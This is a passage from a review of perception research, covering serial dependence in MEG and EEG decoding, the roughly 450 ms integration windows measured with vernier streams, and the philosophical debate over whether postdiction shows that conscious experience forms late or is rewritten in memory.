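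While people were first seeing and storing each cloud, the decoded direction showed no reliable shift. After the cue, it shifted about 10° towards the previous target. Between 400 and 800 milliseconds after the cue, the error in the decoded direction also predicted the error in the person's answer, although the correlation was tiny (0.03). The first cloud's pattern had already shifted by nearly 12° while people held that cloud in memory and the second was on the screen.

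This is evidence that the pull arises after encoding, the stage at which the brain first registers a stimulus. But the evidence against an earlier pull is weak. For the first cloud, the 95 per cent range ran from 11.6° away from the previous target to 6° towards it, so there could have been a pull as large as the one in people's answers.

Shan, Hajonides and Myers (2025), in *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making*, returned to the MEG data from the 20 people who had reproduced gratings and analysed the moments when they answered. In the last two seconds before people finished, the pattern for the remembered grating leaned towards the previous target. The first grating on the same trial still pushed the pattern away from itself. This push appeared soon after the adjustable grating came up, as if the tilt people had stored already included it.

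People were turning a visible grating during this time, so the classifier might have picked up the tilt on the screen instead of the one in memory. In the MEG data, the pattern did not lean in the direction of people's errors, which counts against this explanation. But it did lean that way in a second data set, EEG recordings from 30 people. Shan and colleagues therefore looked at the period after the cue but before people began turning the grating, and still found a pull towards the previous target. During encoding, the EEG data showed neither a pull towards the previous target nor a push away from it. Patterned masks between the gratings may have weakened adaptation in that experiment.

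Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactivation of previous decisions repulsively biases sensory encoding but attractively biases decision-making*, found both stages, repulsion and then attraction, in the same experiment. They showed 29 people a red dot for half a second, then a mask for one second, and then a mouse cursor, which people moved to where the dot had been. They used EEG to measure how brain activity varied with the dot's position and with the position reported on the previous trial. Variation in opposite directions indicates repulsion from the previous report, and variation in the same direction indicates attraction toward it. They found repulsion between 80 and 370 milliseconds after the dot appeared and attraction between 250 and 290 milliseconds after the cursor appeared.

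People with a stronger late pull in their brain activity also had a stronger bias in their answers (a correlation of 0.37), while the early push did not correlate with the bias. But the bias was very small. A change in the previously reported position shifted the present report by only about 0.4 per cent of that change, half the effect of the cursor's starting position.

In a second experiment, 26 people saw two coloured dots, learned from a cue which one mattered, and chose which of two new positions was closer to it. This separated the dot people had seen from the position they had chosen. Past choices explained the next choice better than past dots did, and MEG again showed a push during encoding and a pull during the decision. Luo and colleagues traced the push to visual cortex and the pull to prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The pull was stronger on trials with faster answers.

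The studies therefore agree more on when the attraction appears than on where. Shan and colleagues found it most clearly in sensors at the back of the head, and Yang and Kiyonaga, in *Serial Dependence*, note that the signal Fischer, Kaiser and Bledowski found did not belong to any one region. All of these tasks had a delay before the answer, which tends to increase attraction. Shan and colleagues accept that attraction may arise during perception in tasks that depend less on memory.

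### What could carry the trace

The simplest candidate for the trace is a reduced response in neurons that the earlier stimulus activated. Sheehan and Serences simulated a population of tilt-sensitive neurons whose responses fell after a grating, with the largest drop in neurons tuned to its tilt. The simulation reproduced the repulsion in visual cortex and the loss of precision after similar gratings.

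A reduced response can even lead to attraction, if a later stage of processing corrects for it too strongly. In the earlier example with three channels, brief adaptation to a line at +15° cut one channel's response to a vertical line from 0.5 to 0.45, so the line seemed to lean 0.4° anticlockwise. Suppose a later stage divides that response by the share of the channel's sensitivity that it treats as remaining. The true share is 90 per cent, and 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, which brings the line back to vertical. If the later stage works with 75 per cent, it gets 0.6:

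(−15 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 15 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 1 + 0.6) ≈ +0.7°

Overcorrection makes a grating seem to lean towards the earlier one. In Sheehan and Serences's simulations, it explained people's answers as well as an accurate correction combined with an expectation that tilts stay much the same. The expectation alone explained them poorly. The correction depends on which grating came last, so the later stage needs its own trace of that grating, and reduced responses in visual cortex can't be the only trace.

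Another candidate is persistent firing, in which neurons keep firing after the stimulus ends. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys do this while the animal remembers a location. Fischer, Kaiser and Bledowski describe a 2018 study by Akrami and others in which traces of earlier trials reappeared in the posterior parietal cortex of rats during the pause between trials. These traces lasted through the next trial and predicted the animals' bias.

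Barbosa and colleagues (2020) found that information about the last stimulus reappeared in monkeys' prefrontal cortex just before the next stimulus. The stronger this reactivation was, the more the last stimulus biased the monkeys' responses. In people, a single magnetic pulse to the prefrontal cortex increased the bias. Because the experimenters intervened, this result is better evidence of a cause than a correlation with brain activity is. The signal's disappearance and return suggest that something other than continuous firing stored the information, unless the firing had merely become too weak to detect.

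The trace could be a change in synapses, the connections between neurons. If neurons that fire together strengthen their connections for a few seconds, those connections could keep a trace without ongoing firing. Stein, Barbosa and colleagues tested this idea in people with anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis (*Reduced serial dependence suggests deficits in synaptic potentiation*, 2020). In this illness, antibodies reduce the number of NMDA receptors, which neurons need for some kinds of synaptic strengthening. Patients often have psychosis at first and memory problems for much longer.

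Stein and colleagues tested 16 people recovering from the encephalitis, 17 with schizophrenia, which is also associated with poorly functioning NMDA receptors, and 19 healthy people. Participants saw a dot for a quarter of a second and, after 0, 1 or 3 seconds, clicked where it had been. All three groups were equally precise, and with no delay their answers were slightly repelled from the previous location. As the delay grew, the healthy group's answers became attracted to that location. This attraction was weaker after encephalitis and absent in schizophrenia. After adjusting for antipsychotic drugs, the bias at three seconds was still 1.6° lower in the encephalitis group and 2.5° lower in the schizophrenia group than in healthy people. When 14 of the encephalitis patients returned 3 to 12 months later, their serial dependence had moved towards normal.

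Stein and colleagues then simulated a small prefrontal circuit. Neurons that represented the first location fired during the delay, which strengthened their connections. They stopped firing after the answer, but the stronger connections remained and gradually shifted the next remembered location towards the old one. Weakening this synaptic change reproduced the patients' results. Reducing the excitation of inhibitory neurons instead made serial dependence stronger. Reducing excitation between the memory neurons weakened it but soon caused large errors, whereas the patients were as precise as everyone else.

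This is good evidence that NMDA receptors matter, and the recovery of the same patients makes it stronger. The evidence about synaptic strength is less direct, because the illness affects receptors in many parts of the brain and nobody measured the patients' synapses. *Intact Serial Dependence in Schizophrenia* (Pascucci, Roinishvili and colleagues, 2024) makes the schizophrenia result harder to generalise. After exclusions, the study compared how 22 patients and 26 healthy people reproduced the tilt of noisy gratings. Attraction to the previous tilt peaked at 2.7° in patients and 2.4° in healthy people after trials with an answer, and at about 1.5° and 1.3° after trials without one. Neither group difference was significant. The bar for answering appeared 1.3 seconds after the grating had gone, and Stein's schizophrenia group already differed from healthy people after one second, so the length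 of the delay probably doesn't explain the conflict. Perhaps remembered locations and noisy tilts leave different traces.

Feedback from higher areas can carry a trace to visual cortex, but something must still store the trace first. Cicchini and colleagues inferred such feedback from their illusion experiment. In Luo's MEG experiment, visual cortex carried information about the previous choice during encoding. This might also be feedback, but it came with a push. The late pull at the back of the head in Shan's data could mean that higher areas restore an already biased tilt. Higher areas don't always show a pull, though. Sheehan and Serences describe recordings from monkeys' frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements, where activity shifted away from the last remembered location although the eye movements shifted towards it.

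### From a pattern to a percept

The same grating can produce different recorded activity depending on what came before it, which is direct evidence that the state *s* differs. It is much harder to infer from the recordings how the grating looked. A classifier uses any information in the signal that helps it distinguish the stimuli, and the brain may use the same signal differently. In the overcorrection example, the pattern in visual cortex is repelled from the previous stimulus, while the estimate at the next stage is attracted towards it.

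The size of a neural shift is also a poor guide to how much the last stimulus biases perception. Fischer, Kaiser and Bledowski measured a neural shift about three times the bias in people's answers, and warn that the two scales are not comparable. A leftover signal from the last stimulus can also add to the pattern for the present one, so a classifier may find a shift even if the brain's estimate of the present stimulus has not moved. Hajonides and colleagues found something similar for repulsion. People whose brain activity contained a stronger reversed pattern for the previous grating also showed a larger apparent shift of the present grating away from the previous one (a correlation of 0.83).

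Suppose a grating's pattern in V1 shifts away from the previous grating, but a few seconds later the person reports a tilt too close to the previous one. The grating may have looked repelled, and the person's memory of it may then have drifted toward the previous tilt. Or later stages may have corrected the early signal before the person consciously saw the grating, so that it looked attracted or appeared at its true tilt. The recordings fit each of these possibilities because people reported the tilt only after a delay. Sheehan and Serences call for work with faint stimuli and no memory delay, the conditions where behavioural experiments give the best reason to expect an attractive change in appearance.

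## Over how long a stretch is input combined into one percept?

If later stages correct a visual signal before the person sees anything, the brain must work on each input for a while before the percept forms. Researchers can estimate how long by showing stimuli in such quick succession that people see only one thing. The period over which the brain combines input into one percept is called the integration window. Most measurements of it in vision come from Michael Herzog's group at EPFL in Lausanne.

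### Feature fusion

If a green disc replaces a red one quickly enough, people see a single yellow disc. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, call this feature fusion and add that it also happens with sounds and touches. The group usually studies it with verniers, which are upright lines in two halves, with the lower half slightly to the left or right of the upper one. This shift is the offset. When a vernier with a left offset appears for 30 ms and one with a right offset follows for 30 ms, people see a single, almost straight line.

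Observers have no separate access to the two lines. *Invisibility and interpretation* (Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen, 2014) describes an experiment in which observers who knew about the set-up had to say whether the first or the second line was offset to the right. They were correct about 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The visual system still registers details of each line. In sequences of three verniers, where the middle one had the opposite offset to the others, doubling the middle vernier's brightness affected people's answers as much as doubling its duration from 5 to 10 ms.

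When the second vernier appeared in the middle of a row of 25 copies, people could see the first one and judge its offset almost as well as if it had appeared alone, so vision isn't simply too slow to separate the two. Herzog and colleagues think that the row forms a group, which leaves the first vernier as a separate object.

In *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Scharnowski et al. (2009) applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex to find out how long the brain keeps the two offsets apart. They first adjusted the second offset until each person's answers followed the two lines equally often. Pulses up to 120 ms after the first line appeared made the second offset dominate the answers, while pulses between 120 and 420 ms made the first dominate.

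A pulse can favour one line only if the brain still holds separate information about each. If the brain had merged the two lines by 200 ms, a later pulse could have damaged the merged signal, but the answers would have stayed at 50 per cent, because that signal favoured neither line. The lines were on the screen for a total of 60 ms, so the brain took about seven times as long to finish combining them.

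Light masks, which are patterns or flashes shown close in time to the stimulus, can also change the fused percept. *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color* (Pilz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2013) reports this for verniers, motion and colour. But *Short-Term Visual Memories in Healthy Ageing* (Pilz and Hawes, 2017) reports that for younger adults a mask had an effect only when shown between 100 ms before the lines appeared and 120 ms afterwards. The estimate of how long integration lasts therefore depends on the method. Magnetic pulses may work for longer because they disturb the cortex directly, while a mask has to compete with the lines as a new visual signal.

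The late pulses show when the merging ends. They also show when the percept forms, but only if people see nothing until then. A critic could say that people had already seen something and the pulse changed their memory of it.

### An unseen line and its offset

Features can also combine across different places. The group's main display for this uses metacontrast masking, in which a shape becomes invisible because another appears next to it, without overlapping it, a moment later. According to *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* (2025), the masking is usually strongest at delays of about 20 to 100 ms.

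In the sequential metacontrast display, a central line with an offset appears for 20 ms. After a 30 ms blank, a pair of straight lines appears for 20 ms, one on each side of where the central line was. After another 20 ms, a second pair appears slightly further out, and so on. People see two streams of lines spreading out from the centre. They do not see the central line, but when they attend to one stream, its straight lines seem to have the central line's offset.

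To test whether people had seen the central line, Herzog and colleagues showed the sequence once with it and once without it, and observers could hardly do better than guess which was which. This makes the display a cleaner case of earlier input shaping a present percept than most adaptation and serial dependence effects. In those experiments, people usually see the inducer and could remember it when they answer. Here they can't be recalling the central line's offset, because they never saw the line, and the offset appears to belong to other lines that have none.

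Invisible stimuli can prepare a response, so the unseen offset might push people towards the left or right button without changing how the lines look. In *Evidence for winner-take-all dynamics in long-lasting visual integration*, Holdsworth, Menétrey and colleagues (2026) had people use a mouse to set the size and direction of the offset they perceived, instead of pressing one of two buttons. Several offsets in the same direction produced larger settings than one did. A tendency to press "left" would not explain why the offset looked bigger.

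How visible the central line is may depend on how researchers ask about it. In *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration* (Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues, 2024), eight people rated the visibility of a white central line at 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, perhaps because they counted the start of the streams as a glimpse of the line. They rated a red central line at 2.6. In another experiment in the paper, 18 people said that a red central line looked separate from the white stream, yet its offset still combined with a later one as usual. So the effect doesn't require the line to be invisible, although an invisible line is the best evidence against explicit recall.

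Whether this refutes the input-only claim depends on what counts as the current stimulus *x*. If *x* is whatever reaches the eye at one instant, the claim fails, because the eye receives a straight line while the person sees one with an offset. A defender could let *x* cover the last half second, so that it includes the central line. But that would not account for aftereffects that last for minutes, and it would make the duration of *x* depend on the person and the display, because the integration window does.

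### The edge of a window

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, measured the window by adding a second offset, opposite to the central one, to one of the later lines. They had adjusted the offsets beforehand so that each person reported any one correctly about 75 per cent of the time when it appeared alone. The share of answers matching the central offset should therefore be 75 per cent if only that offset affected the answers, and 25 per cent if only the later one did.

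When the second offset came 290 or 450 ms after the central line, ten observers' answers followed the central offset about 50 per cent of the time, as if the two offsets cancelled out. At 570 ms, only about 25 per cent of answers did, so people were reporting the later offset. The researchers then explained the display to the same observers and asked them to report only the first offset. Nobody could do this when the second offset came at 290 ms, and about half could at 450 ms. Cueing people before or after the display about which offset to report made little difference.

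One explanation is that offsets combine less as the gap between them grows. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues tested this by placing pairs of opposite offsets at different points in the stream.

| Times of the two offsets | Gap | Could people report them separately? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 330 ms | 330 ms | No |
| 0 and 490 ms | 490 ms | Yes |
| 330 and 490 ms | 160 ms | Yes |
| 50 and 210 ms | 160 ms | No |

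The last two rows come from the same eight people. The gap was 160 ms in both, but the offsets combined only when they came early in the stream. When one display had offsets at 0, 330 and 490 ms, the first two combined and people could still report the third, even though the third was much closer to the second in time and space than the first was. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that a window opens when the display starts and closes after about 450 ms, and that only offsets within the same window combine.

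In a longer display, three offsets that all came after 450 ms merged with one another, just as three early ones did, while a single offset on the other side of that boundary stayed separate. Late offsets therefore probably don't stay separate from early ones just because people see the end of the stream better.

The three-offset experiment excluded two of its 11 observers because their answers in the simpler conditions did not show offsets combining at 330 ms. This was reasonable, since the test makes no sense for someone whose window closes earlier, but it limits the result to people whose window closes between 330 and 490 ms.

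### The two-stage model

Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the percept comes only after a long unconscious stage. In the first stage, each line has its own store, or "memory box", which collects evidence *E* about the offset while the line is on the screen:

d*E*/d*t* = −*E*/τ + stim

Here stim is +1 for an offset in one direction, −1 for an offset in the other and 0 for a straight line, and τ sets how quickly evidence leaks away. When the line disappears, its store closes and keeps its value. At 425 ms, the model adds up the stores for all the lines in the attended stream. The second stage starts only after this, when a simulated network of neurons receives the sum with random noise and settles on left or right.

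Suppose the central offset leaves a value of *a* in its store and an opposite offset at 330 ms leaves −*a*. The sum at 425 ms is zero, so noise determines the answer, and half the answers follow the first offset. An offset at 490 ms comes too late for that sum and is included in the next one, where nothing cancels it. Most models of simple decisions would fail to predict the cancellation because they let evidence build up until it crosses a threshold, and the evidence from the first offset would cross it before the second appeared.

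The model fits all the experiments, but the researchers set four of its parameters by hand using the first experiment, and for one condition they gave some observers a longer window of 475 ms. The fit shows that the idea can work, but it gives little indication of how well a model without separate windows would do.

The mouse settings also suggest that opposite offsets are not summed. If they cancelled out, people should often have reported a straight line, but Holdsworth and colleagues found no increase in such reports. People reported left and right offsets almost equally often, and these offsets looked about as large as a single one. So people seem to see only one of the two offsets on each trial, and the 50 per cent average combines trials with different percepts. This is still consistent with a window, because people see one offset and not two. The model's second stage already picks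 a winner, so the model might only need that choice to determine what people see as well as what they answer.

Which offset people report depends partly on the state of the brain before the display begins. In *Pre-stimulus alpha activity modulates long-lasting unconscious feature integration*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2023) found that people reported the first offset more often when their alpha activity, a brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second, had been stronger just before the display, and the second more often when it had been weaker. Together with the mouse settings, this suggests that the same stream can yield different percepts. It supports a role for *s* but not for history, since nobody has traced the differences in alpha activity to earlier stimuli.

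### What sets the length

Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023), in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence*, tested whether the integration window lasts until the brain has enough evidence. In one condition, they replaced the central offset with three smaller ones spread over the first quarter of a second. The evidence arrived later, but the window was no longer than usual.

Adding an extra pair of opposite offsets in the middle of the stream lengthened the period over which input was combined. The two offsets should have cancelled each other out, so Vogelsang and colleagues attribute the change to the extra processing the pair required. However, participants saw each kind of display in long blocks, so they may have come to expect a harder task.

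Time matters more than the number of lines. When the researchers shortened the blanks so that 13 pairs of lines instead of eight appeared in 350 ms, 59 per cent of answers followed an opposite offset at 350 ms, compared with 57 per cent in the normal display. If the number of lines had set the limit, the figure should have been close to 72 per cent, the result for an opposite offset at the thirteenth pair of the normal display.

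Interruptions have little effect on integration. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* (Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog, 2024), offsets still combined when a ring appeared around the stream. In the group's earlier experiments, offsets also combined when an object hid part of the stream or when observers moved their eyes halfway through.

Removing three lines from the stream stopped offsets on either side of the gap from combining, but it did not open a new window. A new window would have included the offsets at both 330 and 490 ms, which would have made the last one harder to report than it was without the gap. People reported it just as easily. Vogelsang and colleagues therefore distinguish the window from the combining that happens within it, since the colours of two cars driving in different directions should not mix even if both cars pass through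 the same window.

People differ in what they combine as well as for how long. In the 2024 experiments with coloured lines, the second offset was sometimes on a red line in a white stream. The offsets combined for the 13 of 18 observers who saw the red line as part of the stream, and much less for the five who saw it as separate. In a stream that alternated between red and white, six observers saw two smoothly moving lines and combined only offsets of the same colour. Seven saw one smoothly moving line and combined offsets of both colours. Five saw one flickering line and combined none.

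These groups are small, and the experiment can't show that seeing the stream one way causes the combining, since both might result from how a person attends to the colours. But the offsets that combined closely matched what people said they saw, which suggests that the results reflect the percept and not just a habit of pressing one button.

### Brain activity during the window

According to the model, the brain should carry information about each offset before it carries information about the combined result. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) looked for this with EEG in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*. Eighteen people watched a 271 ms stream that contained one offset (at 0, 100 or 200 ms), two opposite offsets, or none, and reported the offset they saw.

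A classifier could distinguish brain responses to a stream with one offset from responses to a straight stream about 170 to 240 ms after the offset appeared. People saw the whole stream as offset in each case, but the timing of the brain signal depended on when the offset actually appeared. The signal came first from the back of the head (occipital) and later from nearer the top (centro-parietal).

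The early pattern distinguished streams with two offsets from streams with one. It also distinguished pairs of offsets with different timings, although people can't normally see the two offsets as separate events. The late pattern distinguished correct from incorrect answers, starting between 460 and 570 ms. Menétrey and colleagues interpret the change from the early pattern to the late one as the shift from unconscious processing of separate offsets to the integrated percept. For an offset in the central line, the change happened at about 360 ms, within the 290 to 450 ms range that people's answers had suggested.

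The late pattern is weaker evidence about experience. It resembles the P300, a brain wave that is often missing when people see something but don't have to report it. Finger movements can't explain the pattern, because people didn't answer until around 900 ms, but deciding what to answer could. Menétrey and colleagues accept this, and say that their data can't determine when people consciously see the offset.

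The timing also fits poorly with a window that opens when the display starts. If the brain read out the whole stream at a fixed moment, the pattern should change at the same time whenever the offset appeared. Instead, it changed at about 360 ms for an offset at 0 ms, 460 ms for one at 100 ms and 570 ms for one at 200 ms. Menétrey and colleagues suggest that the offset may open a window and that later events may close it sooner. Yet in the 2019 experiments, offsets at 330 and 490 ms did not combine even when the central line was straight, which implies that the display had already opened the window. The change of pattern may not mark the end of a window.

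Gennari and He (2026), in *Investigating the neural mechanisms underlying the temporal structure of visual awareness*, found a similar pattern with a different display. They used motion-induced blindness, in which a conspicuous target among moving patterns seems to vanish and return although it stays on the screen. MEG activity at 30 to 60 cycles a second continued to reflect the target's presence, while activity below five cycles a second followed whether people saw it. This supports a separation between tracking the input and forming the percept, but it doesn't measure how long input is combined into one percept.

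### Hearing, touch and ordinary scenes

There is no equally detailed measurement for the other senses. Researchers usually compare the senses by temporal resolution, which is how far apart two events must be for people to notice that there are two. Herzog and colleagues (2016) give this as 1 to 3 ms for clicks, about 10 ms for taps on the skin and about 25 ms for flashes. People need a gap of 20 to 50 ms to tell which of two events came first, whether the events reach one sense or two.

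These figures don't show that hearing has a shorter integration window than vision. People can separate two flashes 25 ms apart, yet they combine offsets separated by more than ten times that interval. Hearing may combine sounds over even longer periods. Menétrey and colleagues cite 2019 work by McWalter and McDermott on sound textures such as rain, which listeners can keep hearing for seconds behind an interrupting noise. But this involves filling in a missing sound, which may not depend on the same kind of window.

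What people see also depends on what they hear at about the same time. In the sound-induced flash illusion, a single flash accompanied by two tones looks like more than one flash. Hamilton, Wiener and colleagues (2013), in *Gone in a flash*, reduced the illusion by applying slow, repeated magnetic pulses to the right angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. Their experiment was about where in the brain sight and sound combine rather than the length of time over which they combine.

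Even within vision, the 450 ms window may be specific to streams of moving lines. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues cite a limit of 240 ms for items shown in rapid series at one place, and Menétrey and colleagues suggest that the long window reflects the demands of processing motion. The best reason to think it isn't only about motion is that magnetic pulses had an effect for about as long when the lines stayed in one place. The moving-line and magnetic-pulse results come from the same group, and both use verniers.

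How windows work outside the laboratory is unknown. In the experiments, a line appears on an empty screen, which gives a window an obvious moment to open, but in a street something is always changing. The group tested whether a flash 200 ms before the stream would start the window early, but it did not change which offsets combined. Vogelsang and colleagues point out that the flash might have opened a window of a different length, so even this simple case did not settle what opens one.

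## Is experience formed late, or rewritten in memory?

If the brain combines input for up to half a second, a person may either experience nothing of a display until the combining is finished, or experience its beginning and then forget it. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, and an older and simpler display than the streams of lines shows why.

A red disc appears for 150 ms, the screen goes blank for 50 ms, and a green disc appears a short distance away for another 150 ms. Viewers report one disc that moves across and abruptly turns green about halfway. Kolers and von Grünau described this effect, colour phi, in 1976. The viewer seems to see green in the middle of the path before the green disc has appeared at the end of it. But the brain could not have predicted the green disc, since the next disc could have been blue, or there could have been none, so it must have worked out the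 colour change after the green disc appeared. When a later stimulus influences how people perceive an earlier one, psychologists call the effect postdiction.

In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne named two explanations. In the Stalinesque explanation, the viewer is not conscious of the movement or the colours until the brain has processed the green disc. The viewer then experiences a false sequence constructed by the brain, like the staged evidence in Stalin's show trials. In the Orwellian explanation, the viewer consciously sees a red disc and then a green one, with no movement between them. A moment later the brain replaces the memory of this with a memory of movement, as officials in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrite old newspapers.

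Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that nothing could decide between the two readings. The viewer can't tell which is right, because both end with the same memory and the same sincere report. Brain recordings can't settle the question either, because people who favour different readings could agree on what the brain did at every millisecond and still disagree about whether the editing came before or after the viewer became conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that there is no fact to disagree about. In their view, the brain settles different features at different times and places, and there is no single point at which the result becomes conscious.

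Someone can accept that the viewer can't tell and still reject this conclusion. If an experience is a real event that begins at some time, either a motionless red disc was part of the viewer's experience or it wasn't, whether or not anyone can find out. Dennett and Kinsbourne also need the premise that experiences can't differ in ways nobody could ever detect, and a realist about experience has no reason to accept it.

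Other critics have looked for a difference that an experiment could detect. *Looking ahead* is Fleming and Michel's reply to commentaries on their *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article, which sided with late formation. That article cites an experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn (1995), who showed a target on the left and, 100 ms later, on the right, so that it seemed to move. On half the trials it appeared twice on the left, so people could not prepare for movement. They pressed a key as soon as the target passed the midpoint or, in another condition, as soon as it reached the end. If they had first seen the target at the end and the brain had added the movement afterwards, they should have responded faster to the end. They were equally quick in both conditions, which Fleming and Michel take as a sign that the whole sequence became conscious at once.

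The philosopher Ian Phillips replied that information about the movement and the new position might become available at the same time, even if the full experience of a continuous path took longer. Turner et al. point out that equal times also follow from models in which the brain keeps a timeline of the recent past and updates it as input arrives. The experiment is therefore evidence only against the version of the Orwellian reading in which movement lags measurably behind position.

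### Discrete moments or a sliding window

The Lausanne group has developed the idea of late formation furthest. In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) extend the two-stage model of the moving lines, with its long unconscious stage, to conscious perception in general. They propose that percepts occur only at certain moments, though not at a regular rate. The group had earlier suggested that a percept occurs whenever activity in a network settles into a stable state, which takes longer for harder problems. On this view, a percept can represent movement without itself changing. The brain would represent "moved from left to right" or "lasted 40 ms" as a fixed label, as it does a colour.

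*In the interest of saving time*, by Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, accepts that colour phi is postdictive but denies that this shows perception to be discrete. A window that slides forward continuously could also take in both discs before the viewer sees the movement. The paper also objects that if a single brain state underlies the whole episode, either people don't experience the disc in different places at different times, or their experience changes while the brain state does not.

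If the experience does need a series of states, the brain has to switch between them quickly. If the viewer sees the disc in ten successive positions during the 350 ms display, for example, the brain has to switch about 29 times a second. Fekete and colleagues estimated how the primary visual cortex of an awake monkey responds to brief gratings, and used this estimate to predict its response to a signal that jumps between levels. The predicted activity had distinct steps at two switches a second but changed smoothly at 20. The calculation assumes that responses add up, but recordings from cats suggest that real responses to rapid sequences may be even slower.

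Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, replied that a sliding window predicts percepts that nobody has. At first the window would contain only the red disc, so viewers should see it motionless. Then it would contain both discs and they should see movement, and finally only the green disc, again motionless. Viewers report just one moving disc. Doerig and colleagues agree that different percepts need different brain states, but since one state can encode the whole movement, the brain doesn't need to switch 29 times a second. They accept the philosophical consequence that the experience of motion only seems to extend in time.

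Their first point counts against a window that produces a separate percept at every position, but not against a smoother, which Fekete and colleagues also mention. A smoother estimates what was happening at one moment using input from before and after it, with a delay of roughly 100 ms. In colour phi, the screen is blank from 150 to 200 ms after the red disc appears. With that delay, the estimate for 150 ms uses input up to 250 ms, when the green disc is on the screen. The estimates could therefore run smoothly from red on the left to green on the right, with no separate motionless percept for each window. However, the delay would have to be several times longer to explain the streams of lines.

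White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, reviews a wider family of discrete theories and finds that the evidence does not consistently support any proposed frame length. Rhythms in brain activity don't show that experience has the same rhythm. It is also unclear what sets the boundary of a frame, how one frame connects with the next, and where input is held before it enters one. White mentions a patient with damaged motion vision who saw the world as a series of still images and could not tell when to stop pouring tea. Discrete frames seem to imply that everyone sees as she did, but at a faster rate, unless the brain fills in the gaps or the frames are too short to notice.

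Some of these objections do not apply to the Lausanne view, which has no fixed frame length and lets one percept represent several successive events. The question about boundaries does apply, and the group's experiments left it open. The streams of lines are better evidence for grouping into windows than colour phi is, because the time between two offsets does not by itself determine whether they combine. Even so, unconscious processing in windows could produce a continuous experience. The claim that experience forms late is therefore separate from the claim that it is discrete, and the evidence for postdiction supports the first more directly.

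### How slow is conscious vision?

Fleming and Michel use postdiction to estimate when consciousness begins. They reason that if a shape shown 70 ms after a target makes the target invisible, the target can't have been conscious before the shape appeared. Each such effect therefore gives a lower bound on how long a stimulus takes to become conscious. If a shape shown at 130 ms fails to hide the target, the target may not have been conscious by then, since some other event might still have changed how it looked.

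Fleming and Michel then look for the longest effects. In the Poggendorff illusion, two segments of one straight line look misaligned when a rectangle fills the gap between them. Sugita and colleagues (2018) found that this happened when the rectangle appeared up to 200 ms after the segments. The felt position of a tap can depend on where the next tap lands about 300 ms later. With the streams of lines and the magnetic pulses, the bound rises to between 350 and 450 ms. They conclude that people generally don't see a stimulus consciously until at least 350 ms after it appears, although they say the time may vary with the situation.

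The idea that experience forms late seems absurd when applied to baseball. A ball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 ms, so the batter would swing while still conscious of the ball leaving the pitcher's hand. Fleming and Michel answer that unconscious vision guides the swing. An experience formed later can still represent the swing and the approaching ball as simultaneous, because the time at which an experience occurs need not match the time it represents. On their view, consciousness is too slow for immediate reactions but useful for planning.

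The lower bound depends on ruling out the Orwellian reading, on which the brain rewrites the memory of an experience after the event. If the brain can do this, an effect at 350 ms doesn't show that there was no experience before then. Fleming and Michel reply that one could equally claim that people in ordinary masking experiments consciously see the masked shape and instantly forget it. Using this defence only against the longer effects would be ad hoc. That is a good reason to treat short and long effects alike, but it doesn't settle whether experience forms late in both cases or is rewritten in both.

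Phillips cites evidence that masking may involve some loss of information about the target. Lachter and Durgin found that people were much better at telling a target followed by a mask from two successive masks when they answered very quickly than when they answered slowly, so the information seems to have been available briefly. Fleming and Michel could attribute the quick answers to unconscious vision, but Phillips thinks the evidence that unconscious vision guides action is too disputed to assume this. He prefers a model in which awareness comes quickly but is at first partial, and later processing enriches and revises it. He also rejects the idea of a single moment at which a stimulus becomes conscious, because people detect that something is there, or is moving, before they can identify its features.

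Arstila and Railo argue in *Too slow to see?* that conscious perception can emerge around 200 ms after a stimulus and guide behaviour, and that Fleming and Michel rely on rare effects. De Jong argues in *Conscious vision* that Fleming and Michel's interpretation of postdiction makes consciousness too discrete and serial. The disagreement about speed is partly about how far the results generalise. A bound of 200 ms from the Poggendorff illusion is compatible with Arstila and Railo's estimate. Bounds above 350 ms come mostly from experiments using lines designed to combine, and don't show that someone looking at a single apple has to wait that long to see it consciously.

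Postdiction may not require any delay beyond processing time. In *Keeping Postdiction Simple*, Arstila defends two ideas that postdiction seems to contradict: that experience lags behind the stimulus only by the time processing takes, and that people experience events in the order in which the brain finishes processing them. He proposes that visual processing of a stimulus ends when feedback from later visual areas finishes acting on the primary visual cortex. Signals from a later stimulus interact with this feedback, so they can affect the outcome for an earlier stimulus that the brain is still processing. This account fits apparent motion and masking, but it is harder to extend to intervals of 300 ms or more because such feedback usually occurs within about 150 ms.

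### The cost for theories of sensory consciousness

Michel and Doerig base an argument on that gap in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*. According to local theories, suitable activity in sensory areas is enough for conscious experience, given some background conditions such as being awake. In the best-known version, Victor Lamme's, the crucial activity is feedback between visual areas 100 to 150 ms after a stimulus.

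Michel and Doerig consider the streams with two opposite offsets more than 300 ms apart. People readily report the first offset when no second one follows, so the first line must be strong enough to trigger the feedback. The brain can't withhold that feedback because of an opposite offset that hasn't appeared yet, so the feedback must occur in both cases. Yet people can't report the first offset separately when the opposite one follows.

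A defender of Lamme could object that neighbouring lines mask the central line in all these displays, which may block its feedback. But the straight lines that come soon after it also seem offset. On a local theory, people should become conscious of those lines well before the opposite offset arrives, so the same problem arises one or two lines later.

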